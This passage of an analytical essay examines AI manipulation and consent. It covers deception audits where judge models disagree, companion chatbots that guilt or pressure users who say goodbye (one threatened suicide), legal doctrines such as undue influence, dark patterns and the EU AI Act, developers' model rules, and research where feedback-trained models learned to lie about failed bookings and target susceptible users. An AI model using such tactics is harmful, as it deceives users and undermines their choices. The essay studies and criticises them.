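The more basic difficulty is that someone can be willing to agree without having agreed, as in the first version of Ana's case. On Tarsney's definition, a message that tricks her into sending her records to the clinic isn't manipulative about that choice if she would have endorsed sending them.

### Deception without intent

Philosophers traditionally say that deceiving someone requires an intention to mislead. Fogliato, Palia and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) leave this requirement out in *ASSERT*. They built a system that turns a written description of a behaviour into an automated test of an AI model. In their main example, the behaviour is deception, and the tester has only a transcript and some documents to check it against. The tester can use these to identify a false statement but can't reliably tell why the model produced it.

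They therefore define conversational deception as a material misrepresentation. The model must convey something that conflicts with the documents, or claim more certainty than they support. It can do this by implication or omission. The misrepresentation is material if correcting it would plausibly make a non-trivial difference to a user's understanding, reliance or decision. Clearly signalled fiction and trivial errors don't count.

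There is good legal precedent for leaving intent out of the definition of manipulation. An honest misstatement can make a contract voidable. Carroll and colleagues report that most American law on deceptive trade practices doesn't require intent, although courts treat intent as important evidence.

But we lose a basis for blame and a way to predict what will happen next. If the assistant mixes up two patients and tells Ana about a doctor's request that never happened, it needs better record-keeping. A model that invents such requests whenever they help it win agreement may invent something else after its developer fixes that particular lie.

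Carroll and colleagues discuss ways to define intent without assuming that a system has a mind. Henry Ashton, one of the colleagues, has proposed a test inspired by criminal law. Under this test, a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The test is difficult to apply to a language model because it is hard to find out what the model foresees.

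Developers could get some evidence by changing the incentive. Suppose a company runs 1,000 test conversations in which the assistant's instructions mention a fee, and 1,000 in which they don't. If the assistant invents a doctor's request 40 times with the fee and twice without it, the inventions are not random errors. This wouldn't prove intent in the ordinary sense, but the company would learn that correcting individual facts probably won't be enough.

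Deception is still hard to measure when its definition leaves out intent. Fogliato and colleagues ran 120 conversations between OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a simulated user, then had three models judge the same transcripts. The share judged free of violations was 82 percent with GPT-5.5 as the judge, 80 percent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and 95 percent with xAI's Grok 4.3. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed on 26 conversations despite their similar totals.

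When the researchers tested the other models in the same way, the ranking depended on the judge. Opus 4.7 scored 64 percent when GPT-5.5 judged it and 97 percent when it judged itself. Each of these two models came first when it was the judge. An auditor who reports only one judge's scores could easily give the wrong impression of which model is more honest.

### Three questions for an auditor

The legal tests suggest that, besides noting whether the model made a false statement, an auditor should record what the statement misrepresented, whether it concerned the act the user agreed to or a reason for agreeing, and whether it affected this user's decision.

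The first two questions distinguish between cases that a single deception score counts as the same. "This saves a private copy" and "your doctor asked for this" are both material misrepresentations, but only the claim about the private copy means that Ana never agreed to the transfer.

The third question is about a particular person. The Microsoft definition refers to what would matter to "a user", which is closer to the reasonable-person test. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who thinks such tests fail when a company can aim an advertisement at one person at one moment of the day. The particular-listener test works better in those cases, but, as with Ana's sister and the new clinic, only if the auditor can see what the assistant knew about her.

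Fogliato and colleagues count a material misrepresentation even if the model later corrects it, which is sensible for measuring how often a model misleads people. But if the assistant tells Ana that it was wrong about her doctor before she says yes, and she understands the correction, that mistake no longer undermines her consent. An auditor interested in consent therefore needs to know whether the user agreed before or after the correction.

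### Maya links her bank account

An invented conversation shows how much the definitions differ. Maya uses a budgeting app whose assistant tells her that the app earns a commission if she links her bank account to a savings company. She asks how long the company keeps her transactions. The assistant answers "thirty days", but the period in the company's public privacy policy is seven years. When Maya hesitates, the assistant adds that good parents don't put off saving, and she agrees to link the account.

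Suppose also that Maya would still link her account if she knew about the seven years and had a week to think, because the interest rate is so good.

| Definition or test | "Thirty days" | "Good parents don't put off saving" |
|---|---|---|
| Eight cues (Akbulut and colleagues) | Probably no cue | Appeal to guilt |
| Biases or misrepresentation (El-Sayed and colleagues) | Manipulative | Manipulative if it is likely to degrade her decision |
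| Four features (Carroll and colleagues) | Covert, but intent and harm are unclear | Probably not manipulative, since she can see it |
| Semi-ideal conditions (Tarsney) | Deceptive about storage, not manipulative about linking | Not manipulative about linking |
| Hidden influence | Manipulative | Not manipulative |
| Trickery | Manipulative | Manipulative if the guilt is unwarranted |
| Pressure | Not manipulative | Manipulative, if only mildly |
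| Material misrepresentation (Fogliato and colleagues) | Deceptive | Not deceptive |
| Legal questions about fraud | False, and about the extent of the intrusion | Nothing false to assess |

A company would find the remark about parents by counting cues and the lie by looking for misrepresentation, but neither method alone would find both. Under Tarsney's definition, neither statement manipulated Maya into linking her account, because she made the choice she would have endorsed.

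Maya agreed to let the company keep her transaction data for thirty days. If judges applied section 892B of the Restatement to private information, her permission would probably cover only the first thirty days, even though she would have agreed to seven years if asked.

It is less clear whether she could cancel the whole arrangement. Her question about storage suggests she cared about it, but she was still hesitating after the answer and agreed only after the remark about parents. The transcript doesn't show whether the answer or the remark persuaded her. The company would learn more from a reveal-and-compare experiment with the correct figure.

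### Manipulation without a false belief

The last column of the table raises an objection to using fraud law as a model. In the fifth version of Ana's case, the assistant wins her agreement through guilt and repetition, without lying or hiding a fee. An auditor looking for misrepresentation would find none and give the assistant a perfect score. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that manipulation needn't involve a false belief, since someone can take advantage of a person's emotions without misleading her.

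An audit that covers what the assistant implies, as well as what it states, can answer part of the objection. If the assistant writes that Ana is letting her doctor down, and her doctor doesn't mind either way, the audit could catch the false implication. The trickery view also counts guilt as faulty when it is out of proportion, but then the auditor has to decide how guilty a patient should feel about keeping her records private.

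Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, has tried to bring trickery and pressure under one definition. He argues that manipulation works by getting people to make mistakes. Trickery produces a mistaken belief or emotion, while pressure gets someone to act against her better judgement. This describes Ana well if she still thinks she should refuse when she says yes. It fits less well if she sensibly decides that agreeing is the easiest way to stop the messages, because she may have made no mistake even though the pressure got her to agree.

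It therefore seems better to test for pressure separately, as the law does with undue influence, than to keep broadening the idea of a false statement to cover it. A definition of AI manipulation can include both trickery and pressure, as long as the auditor records which one occurred. The philosopher Anne Barnhill similarly suggests that, in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that people object to and asking whether it really is a problem.

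A definition of manipulation that includes pressure still has to exclude acceptable persistence. If an app reminds a patient twice about an overdue blood test, she may feel some pressure and even a little guilt, but few people would say the app had manipulated her.

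## Companion apps that resist a goodbye: pressure without a lie

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, and their makers profit when users stay and subscribe. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied what these chatbots write when a user says goodbye. According to the HBS AI Institute's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), which summarises the latest version of the research, more than a third of the replies pressed the user to stay. Many of those replies contained no false statement.

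### Twelve hundred goodbyes

The researchers studied farewells because a user who says goodbye has clearly shown that she wants to leave. The Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that between 11 and 20 percent of users, depending on the data, explicitly said goodbye before leaving. On some apps, more than half did so after longer conversations.

The team then tested six apps, collecting 200 farewell replies from each. Each conversation was new and ran for four exchanges before a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read the replies and found emotional manipulation in 59 percent of those from PolyBuzz, 57 percent from Talkie, 31 percent from Replika, 26.5 percent from Character.ai and 13.5 percent from Chai, an average of 37 percent across those five apps. They found none in the replies from Flourish, an app designed for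 mental wellbeing, so a company can evidently build a companion that doesn't manipulate users when they say goodbye.

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was going too soon. Others implied that she would hurt the chatbot by leaving (21 percent), pressed her with questions (20 percent) or hinted at something she would miss (16 percent). In 13 percent, the chatbot described holding her back, sometimes physically, and in 3 percent it ignored her goodbye.

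These were scripted goodbyes after very short chats, so they show how the apps treat a newcomer. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied longer relationships. They interviewed 16 people who had been romantically involved with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed them to keep talking and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The study can't show how common these tactics are, because it had only 16 volunteers and the researchers approached some of them because they had posted about their experiences online, but the tactics clearly don't stop once a user has settled in.

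### What kept people talking

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and his colleagues had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Participants then said goodbye, and Jessie answered with one of six replies, chosen at random. After the reply, participants could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
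|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a calm and peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" and a plea to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Has "one more thing" to say first | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Manipulative farewells reportedly increased engagement up to 14 times. The ratio is that large mostly because hardly anyone wrote back after the polite reply. The difference in time is easier to interpret. The most effective message kept people for an extra 82 seconds on average.

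Participants also rated how they felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages people wrote in response to the other tactics. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of these effects. This evidence is weaker because the researchers could randomly assign the replies but not the feelings.

The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message. Three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and more than two fifths were polite about it. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". So some of what the study counts as engagement was people trying to leave.

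In another experiment, with 1,160 people, "one more thing" worked about as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, and it again didn't make people enjoy the chat more. Curiosity seems to work without much of a relationship. Guilt might depend more on one, and no one can form a close bond with Jessie in 15 minutes, so the experiments may underestimate how strongly guilt affects someone who has confided in a companion for a year.

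A final group of 1,137 people each read one of the exchanges and judged the company behind it. The needy reply and the grabbed arm made them much more inclined to give up the app, but "one more thing" didn't. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are "not very good at detecting" this tactic. Participants did rate it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but they didn't hold it against the company. The HBS AI Institute adds that curiosity is less effective at keeping people talking when they perceive an intent to manipulate. As in the UK experiment, knowing a chatbot's aim seems to offer some protection.

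### Staying, paying and disclosing more

It isn't obvious that any of this involves consent. A user who stays for another 82 seconds hasn't permitted anything that would otherwise wrong her, because the chatbot doesn't need her permission to send a message in an app she has opened. A shopkeeper who took a customer by the arm and told her she wasn't going would commit battery, but a chatbot that types the same words hasn't touched the user, and she can close the app.

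Consent matters more when the user agrees to pay. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) went through five of the most popular companion apps, from opening an account to cancelling a subscription. They looked for "dark patterns", designs that manipulate people's options or information for the company's benefit and at the user's expense. All five apps had many that encouraged users to spend money or keep using the app. For example, HiWaifu shows a full-screen video advertisement every time a user opens a chat and suggests similar characters every time they close one, and Linky has slot-machine games.

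Users also disclose more the longer they stay. Someone who tells a companion about her marriage gives the company information that it may want to keep, analyse or sell, and it may need her permission to do so. This disclosure is probably the most serious consequence of a failed goodbye. The farewell experiments counted seconds, messages and words, but they didn't measure disclosure or payments.

### Why a test for lies finds so little

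A company could remove every false statement from its chatbot's replies to a goodbye and still keep the tactic that works best. "You're leaving already?" is a question, not a claim, and "One more thing" becomes true as soon as the chatbot adds something. An auditor could object to "I need you" because the software doesn't need anyone, but a company would answer that its users know they are talking to a character. Whoever is right, "I need you" was the least effective of the five manipulative replies.

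Companion apps also mislead people in ordinary ways. Rauh and colleagues counted 87 places where the five apps misled users or hid or delayed information they needed. Chen and Hiniker describe a similar, earlier case in which the dating company Match Group drew people back with notices that someone liked them, a practice that became known as "fake love". The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, obtained a permanent order that restricted Match Group's deceptive advertising and required it to make cancelling simpler. Such a notice is false if there is no admirer, so an ordinary test for misrepresentation can detect it.

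But such a test can't detect pressure, because a user can be pressured without being left with a false belief, as Ana is in the fifth version of her case.

### Whether a companion can exert undue influence

Undue influence is the obvious doctrine to consider, since it doesn't require a lie. Faraoni (2024) explains in *A Contract Law Perspective on Manipulative Persuasive Technology* that English judges put more weight on the relationship between the parties than the American judges in *Odorizzi* did.

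To prove undue influence directly in England, a claimant has to show that the other party could influence her and did, that the influence was undue, and that it led to the transaction. Judges have found undue influence in cases of harassment, fear of a confrontation, threats to abandon someone and moral blackmail. If a man threatened suicide to stop his girlfriend from cancelling his allowance, she would have a good case. A companion app that makes the same threat when a user tries to cancel her subscription does something very similar.

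She can also rely on a presumption. If she placed trust in the other party, and the transaction is so large or unwise that ordinary motives such as friendship or charity don't explain it, the other party has to show that she acted freely. Courts assume that doctors influence their patients and solicitors their clients, and they have said the same of engaged couples. In other relationships, she has to prove that she trusted the other party, but not that the other party dominated her.

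Some companion users could arguably prove it. HiWaifu advertises a "Virtual Wife, or Loving Boyfriend", and a company that does this should expect users to trust the character. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that developers usually design companions to remember details such as birthdays and relatives' names to build rapport. In an archive recording that Karpas uses, the sociologist Sherry Turkle observes that people feel they are in a relationship with a machine even when they know it doesn't understand them.

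The company might answer that its customer trusted a character but made her contract with a business. English courts faced a similar problem when husbands pressed their wives to guarantee their debts to a bank. The bank could lose the guarantee if it had reason to suspect the pressure and didn't take reasonable steps to make sure the wife understood and agreed freely. A companion company is in a worse position than the bank, because it created the character that pressured the customer.

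Faraoni doubts that undue influence can deal with AI manipulation, partly because people don't perceive the system influencing them and so can't have a relationship with it. That reasoning fits software that quietly rearranges a shopping page, but not a companion app, which its user may talk to every night.

The size of the transaction is a bigger obstacle. If a lonely man spends his savings on virtual gifts for a companion, the purchase calls for an explanation, but a subscription of ten dollars a month doesn't. A company that takes ten dollars each from a million people will therefore never face the presumption. Direct proof is still possible, but few people would go to court over ten dollars. And if someone only stays in the chat, there is no transaction to cancel.

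### California's rule against dark patterns

Undue influence only makes a contract voidable, but California's privacy statute goes further, providing that "agreement obtained through use of dark patterns does not constitute consent" (quoted in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Enforcement Advisory No. 2024-02*, 2024). Under rules in force since January 2026, a company that uses dark patterns to get permission to sell someone's information is "in the position of never having obtained the consumer's consent" (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2026).

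Contract law reserves that result for cases like that of the man who signed a promissory note believing it was a receipt. In California, a user can get the same result if a company impaired her choice, even if she understood exactly what she was agreeing to. She doesn't need to prove a lie, a relationship of trust or a large loss.

An interface is a dark pattern if it "has the effect of substantially subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". The company's intent counts as evidence but isn't decisive. If a company unintentionally impairs users' choice, then finds out and leaves the design in place, the design is still a dark pattern. This test suits chatbots well because De Freitas and his colleagues couldn't tell whether developers had written the farewell tactics into the apps' instructions or the models had learned them in training.

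Under the rules, for example, a countdown clock is misleading if the offer doesn't expire. An app that finds cheap petrol can't require users to accept the sale of their location data as part of the service. A request for permission to sell data can't offer only "Yes" and "Ask me later", because this implies that the company will keep asking. Refusing must not take longer or be harder than agreeing.

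The rules cover the methods a business uses to obtain consent, including its language, though the drafters evidently had buttons and banners in mind. If an assistant asks for consent in a chat, the chat is presumably one of those methods. If the assistant accepts the first "yes" but answers every "no" with another message, refusing takes longer than agreeing, which is the kind of imbalance the rules forbid.

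It is harder to say how much pressure counts as "substantial". A company could measure the effect by randomly varying how its chatbot asks. Suppose 40 of every 100 users agree to share their data when it asks once, 50 when it politely asks three times, and 70 when it asks three times and adds that a refusal would hurt its feelings. The appeal to the chatbot's feelings persuaded 20 more users in every 100. But a good argument might have persuaded just as many, and nobody would call that an impairment. So the Californian test still depends on a view about which influences are fair, and philosophers disagree about that when they define manipulation.

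The rule also covers only personal information. It could invalidate a companion app user's consent to the sale of her conversations, but not her subscription or her decision to stay up talking until two in the morning.

### Article 5 of the AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act covers all kinds of decisions, and it bans certain manipulative systems instead of just voiding the consent they obtain. The ban has applied since February 2025. A farewell message falls under it only if the message meets all of the ban's several elements.

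The system must use a subliminal technique, meaning one that works below the level of awareness, or one that is purposefully manipulative or deceptive. A user reads Jessie's "one more thing", so it isn't subliminal, but it may well be manipulative. If the model learned the habit without anyone asking for it, the company could argue that the manipulation wasn't purposeful.

The European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines are meant to help distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. Lawful persuasion can appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it is open about its aims and leaves the person free to decide. By this standard, a companion app could tell a user that it had enjoyed the conversation. Inventing a reason for the user to stay because the company wanted longer sessions would be harder to defend.

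The guidelines also consider whether the user consented to the influence. A smoker who signs up for an app that nags him about cigarettes has asked to be nagged, and someone who designs a jealous character for a story has asked for jealous messages. But most companion users haven't agreed to have the app argue with them whenever they want to go to bed. If a company asked for that agreement after users had been closely attached to their companions for months, it would also have to show that they didn't agree because of the attachment.

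The technique must also aim to materially distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision and so leading her to one she wouldn't otherwise have made. The researchers in the farewell experiments assigned the replies at random, so the results are good evidence that people stayed when they otherwise would have left, but not that they were less able to decide. People need little information to decide to leave a chat, and most of those who wrote back still said they were going.

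The decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. An extra 82 seconds isn't significant harm. If someone said goodbye four times a day and stayed 82 seconds longer each time, she would lose about 33 hours in a year, assuming the trick kept working. Even that might not be significant harm unless the lost time also made her lose sleep or money, or hurt her health.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Loneliness isn't listed, although it often accompanies the factors that are. This ban also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm.

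In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) worries that a chatbot could worsen someone's state of mind over weeks or years through conversations that each seem insignificant. He accepts that the Act covers harms that accumulate over time, but he doubts that it will prevent them. He also doubts that labels like the one Article 50 requires will help much.

### A motive that software creates

Faraoni thinks contract law should examine why a person wanted the contract. English and Italian courts currently mostly ignore private motives, such as a buyer's wish to impress her friends. They ask what the parties agreed and whether one of them lied or made threats.

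He argues that AI makes this approach inadequate. Software can collect enormous amounts of data about a person and identify the biases that lead her to decide quickly and without much thought. It can then steer her with prompts that adjust to her responses, which he calls a "hypernudge". In one of his examples, a system sells someone an e-cigarette without telling her anything untrue. She is convinced, so no existing rule about mistake or fraud applies, but the system has influenced her motive for buying.

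His remedy is to treat the motive as part of consent whenever an AI has manipulated that motive. A contract formed this way would be "para-void", a new category between void and voidable.

The obvious objection is that all good sales talk works on motives. A florist who reminds a customer of his upcoming wedding anniversary is using the customer's motive to sell roses. If that were grounds for cancelling, buyers could cancel almost any sale. The judges in *Odorizzi* had the same concern about impulse purchases.

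Faraoni accepts that people can also find a customer's motive and mirror her language and posture to win her over. He answers that AI does this with unprecedented power and without her noticing. That answer would keep the human florist's sales valid. But suppose the florist buys an app that looks up anniversaries and sends reminders. It would be silly to let a customer return his roses, even though the app uses personal data and he doesn't know how it times the reminders. A confidence trickster who studies a widow for six months uses no software and does something far worse.

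A better rule would distinguish between finding a motive and creating one by unfair means. A roofer who notices missing tiles can offer to replace them. If he secretly broke the tiles himself, he shouldn't be able to keep the fee, even if the repair is excellent and the price is fair. Similarly, a companion app can offer to talk when it detects that someone is lonely. But if it discourages her from seeing her friends, then sells her a subscription because she has nobody else to talk to, it is more like the roofer who broke the tiles. This rule would leave nearly all sales talk alone, but someone would have to prove what caused her loneliness, which is much harder than proving who broke a tile.

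### Months of conversation and a later yes

Slow influence raises a harder problem, because there may be no pressure left by the time a person agrees. Suppose Leah has talked to a companion app every evening for eight months. At the start, she would never have let the company sell her conversations. Now the app openly asks for her permission and explains everything, and she sincerely agrees, though it would have accepted a refusal the first time.

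Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, discusses this kind of problem in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, a post on the Blog of the APA, using an example that doesn't involve AI. You offer a visitor an ornament from your shelf because you always want others to have what they want. You have this preference because your family punished you whenever you sought anything for yourself. The preference is now your own, and you endorse it when you think about it. Pettigrew still thinks it would be somewhat wrong for the visitor to take the ornament, though less wrong than if you hadn't offered it.

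Philosophers and social theorists have discussed such cases under names like "adaptive preferences", "deformed desires" and "false consciousness". Pettigrew is puzzled that the preference itself seems fine, since plenty of admirable people are generous. The problem must lie in how the preference was formed, but it can't be outside influence alone, because that shapes nearly all our preferences.

Pettigrew then describes Holt, who doesn't want children but has one because of unfair pressure from a partner and from society. Looking after the child changes what Holt notices, and pretend games that once seemed dull become a way to form a bond. If Holt later agrees to have another child, Pettigrew thinks that consent is fully effective, even though Holt would never have formed the preference without the pressure.

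The difference, in his view, is how much room each process leaves a person to make up her own mind. Punishment leaves little, and so does a society that gives people only one view of what makes a life worthwhile, because they lack the ideas they would need to think differently. Holt had to pay attention to a child, but was free to decide what to make of the experience.

Leah could likewise have come to say yes in several ways. Perhaps she learned what the company does with its data and decided she didn't mind. That is close to Holt's case, and her consent seems fine. Perhaps the companion turned cold whenever she kept something back, until she no longer wanted to. Then she resembles the child who learned not to want things. Or it may have told her for months that only people with something to hide care about privacy, while she talked to hardly anyone else. Her opinion would then be sincere,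 but she would have very little to test it against.

This seems roughly right but is hard to apply, because most real histories would contain a bit of all three. A companion can also influence what Leah attends to, so her attention isn't always free. Pettigrew limits his discussion to strong social pressure that arises from injustice, and a company could deny that its product exerts such pressure. Holt's partner gets what he wanted by treating Holt badly, so some readers may doubt that the later consent is as good as any other.

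Slow influence isn't necessarily powerful, either. In the eight-week covert study by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, a chatbot hardly changed anyone's political opinions. But those participants weren't in love with the chatbot, and people may give up privacy from a partner more easily than a view about universal basic income.

The English Court of Appeal considered slow influence in *Allcard v Skinner* (1887). In the 1870s, a woman named Allcard had joined a religious sisterhood, promised poverty and obedience, and given the head of it almost everything she owned. The sisterhood's rules discouraged members from asking outsiders for advice. The court found no pressure on her beyond what her training, her vows and the rules had naturally produced. It still held that the gifts could have been set aside for undue influence, because she hadn't been free to get independent advice. She lost because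 she had waited about six years after leaving before she sued.

Nobody can reconstruct with much confidence how eight months of influence shaped Leah's yes, but we can ask whether she had a chance to consider the request away from the companion. The company could make the request on a separate screen, in neutral language, and give her a week to answer. It could also remind her of what she chose in the first month. Her earlier choice isn't automatically the true one, since people are entitled to change their minds, but seeing both choices would let her decide which she agrees with.

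### Ana gives in

In the fifth version of the records example, the assistant is open about its fee but keeps asking and playing on Ana's guilt. Suppose she refuses five times and agrees to the sixth request.

Under English contract law, Ana would have a reasonable claim of undue influence. A health assistant invites trust, and repeated appeals to guilt come close to moral blackmail. The presumption of undue influence might not help her, because sending records to a clinic that will treat her is ordinary and hardly calls for an explanation. She would then have to prove the influence directly, but unlike most victims of pressure, she has a transcript. The company would fairly point out that she could have closed the app, though Odorizzi could also have asked his visitors to leave. If she wins, the agreement is voidable, but setting it aside is of limited use once the clinic's staff have read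 her file.

The Californian rule would help her more. The assistant would have accepted a single yes, but it kept asking after five refusals and made each one unpleasant. If this substantially impaired her choice, she never consented to the transfer, even though the fee was disclosed. However, the privacy statute exempts medical information that other medical privacy laws govern, so it may not cover her records. Her case would be much clearer if the assistant had instead pestered her for permission to sell her shopping history.

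Article 5 would probably not help her. A clinic that treats her competently and keeps her records safe hasn't done her significant harm, even though the repeated appeals to guilt may be manipulative and she probably wouldn't have agreed without them. If the clinic leaked her psychiatric history to her employer, the harm would be serious, but the company might still escape the ban if nobody could reasonably have expected the leak.

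Ana's case would look different if she had first refused because she thought the clinic charged for opening a file, and the assistant had asked again only after explaining that it doesn't. The explanation would have given her a better reason to agree. The fifth and sixth requests gave her no new reason and just made her want them to stop.

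## The rules AI companies write for their models, and what training does

An assistant that asks Ana for her records six times, playing on her guilt, would probably break its developer's rules, though it may not break any law that would help her. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and they train their models to follow these documents.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and character that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. OpenAI has published its rules in a Model Spec since 2024 and released the eighth version on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values under which OpenAI now groups these rules: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the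 blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the new version similar in substance to the previous one. He also thinks that OpenAI relies on rules of action, while Anthropic relies on character and virtue.

### Lies and misleading truths

Anthropic wants Claude to "basically never" lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. The rule covers white lies, as well as false impressions created by technically true statements or selective emphasis. A chatbot that praised sponsored books at length and described the others flatly would break this rule even if every sentence were true.

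The rule applies however minor the lie is. If an assistant deliberately told Ana the wrong year for the clinic's opening, it would break the rule, even though the lie wouldn't affect her consent.

Anthropic defines deception partly in terms of consent, as trying to create false beliefs that people haven't agreed to and wouldn't agree to if they understood what was happening. Taken alone, this definition is more lenient than its ban on white lies, because many people would agree to let a friend lie to them about a bad haircut.

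OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) treats silence differently from false statements. By default, the model should not tell users things it knows to be untrue, or deliberately withhold information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth". Its materiality test for withholding is broader than the law's, because a fact can change what someone understands without affecting any decision she makes.

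Under the 2026 version, models should be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are unsure of. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, adds that a model shouldn't tell people what they seem to want to hear.

Two of the new provisions resemble a ban on lies about the act itself. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that a model must not give unfounded accounts of what it has saved, deleted or forgotten. The model also needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that would burden the user much more than her request implies. An assistant that promised to save a private copy of Ana's records but sent them to a clinic would break both rules.

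The side-effects rule also covers honest mistakes. The 2025 Spec gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all her files. As with the agent and the cleanup script, the harm may have been unintended, but the user hadn't agreed to the deletion.

### Fair and unfair influence

Anthropic describes manipulation as influencing people through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency, which is close to the definition most philosophers start from. It also gives examples of legitimate means, which are more useful for training than the definition. Claude may share evidence, give demonstrations and make well-reasoned arguments. It may also appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest if the appeal is "accurate and relevant".

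Suppose a man asks whether he should take the blood pressure tablets he keeps forgetting. If he has said that his daughter is frightened of losing him, Claude could remind him of that, because her fear is real and bears on the decision. It could not tell Ana that she is letting her doctor down if the doctor doesn't mind either way.

The constitution also has a rough test for hidden influence. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This test would catch the concealed fee in the fourth version of Ana's case, but not the assistant's open, repeated asking in the fifth. Anthropic deals with pressure separately, by forbidding Claude to manipulate users against their interests through false urgency, threats or exploiting their emotions.

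OpenAI's firmest rule about manipulation concerns how people use its models. In the 2025 Spec, the company says it won't allow their use for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy, and Mowshowitz reports that these red lines haven't changed. The rule clearly covers a campaign to mislead a million voters, but it is less clear whether it covers an assistant that makes a single patient feel guilty.

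Other parts of the Spec come closer to Ana's case. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 version, says models should avoid steering users with an agenda and should give critical feedback when appropriate. The 2026 version adds that models should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. When this fits the user's goals, a model should encourage her relationships with other people rather than replace them. A companion app that discouraged a lonely user from seeing her friends would do the opposite.

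The new Spec also discusses users who might change their minds if they thought for longer. A model can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". If Ana would gladly have sent her records to the clinic but nobody asked her, this principle protects her, while Tarsney's definition doesn't.

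### Instructions the user cannot see

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell their models to businesses that build their own products with them. Anthropic calls these businesses operators, and OpenAI calls them developers. They can give the model instructions that the user never sees. The 2025 Spec acknowledges that users may not know about a developer's messages and that "their goals may not align with the developer's goals".

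Anthropic lets operators restrict what Claude does, give it another name and keep their instructions confidential, but it doesn't let them use Claude against its users. Even if an operator tells it to, Claude should not manipulate users against their interests or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, as Wongbandue did.

OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override a rule at the "root" level, and only OpenAI can change one at the "system" level. Developer instructions rank next, then user instructions, then "guidelines", which context can override implicitly. The ban on lying in the 2025 Model Spec was a user-level default, which either a developer or a user could override explicitly. So how well it protected users depended partly on higher-ranking rules and on OpenAI's separate usage policies.

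OpenAI accepts stricter duties for its own products. It promises ChatGPT users access to the important rules behind a model's behaviour, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits OpenAI never to use its own hidden instructions to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. OpenAI encourages other developers to be as open but doesn't require it. If a health company builds Ana's assistant on one of OpenAI's models, she has no equivalent promise that she can find out about the fee.

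Any rule against lying needs an exception for role play, since a model playing a villain has to say false things. Anthropic's honesty rules cover only sincere assertions, so brainstorming, persuasive essays and role play that the user has set up don't count as lying. The exception is right for a user writing a hospital drama, but it wouldn't cover an AI companion's false statements when the operator wrote the character and the user thinks she is real.

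The companies' rules correspond to the legal tests as follows.

| Rule | Nearest legal idea |
|---|---|
| No unfounded claims about what the model saved or deleted (OpenAI) | Lie about the act |
| Specific permission for unexpected side effects (OpenAI) | Act outside the consent, even without a lie |
| No withholding of facts that materially change understanding (OpenAI, 2025) | Materiality |
| No lies, including white lies (Anthropic) | Stricter than either test |
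| Only accurate and relevant appeals to emotion (Anthropic) | Stricter than either test |
| No false urgency, threats or exploitation of emotions (Anthropic) | Partly undue influence |

### Models trained on approval

A model can learn to break these rules even if nobody tells it to. In one common kind of training, the developer collects scores for many of the model's replies and adjusts the model to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the scores come from users, the model becomes more likely to say whatever pleases them, including lies.

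In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a model that helped people book travel learned to tell them that the booking had gone through when the booking system had returned an error. In another setting, which resembled therapy, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour, such as drug use, in users who rated encouragement highly.

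In the most worrying result, only 2 percent of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, but the model learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with nearly everyone else.

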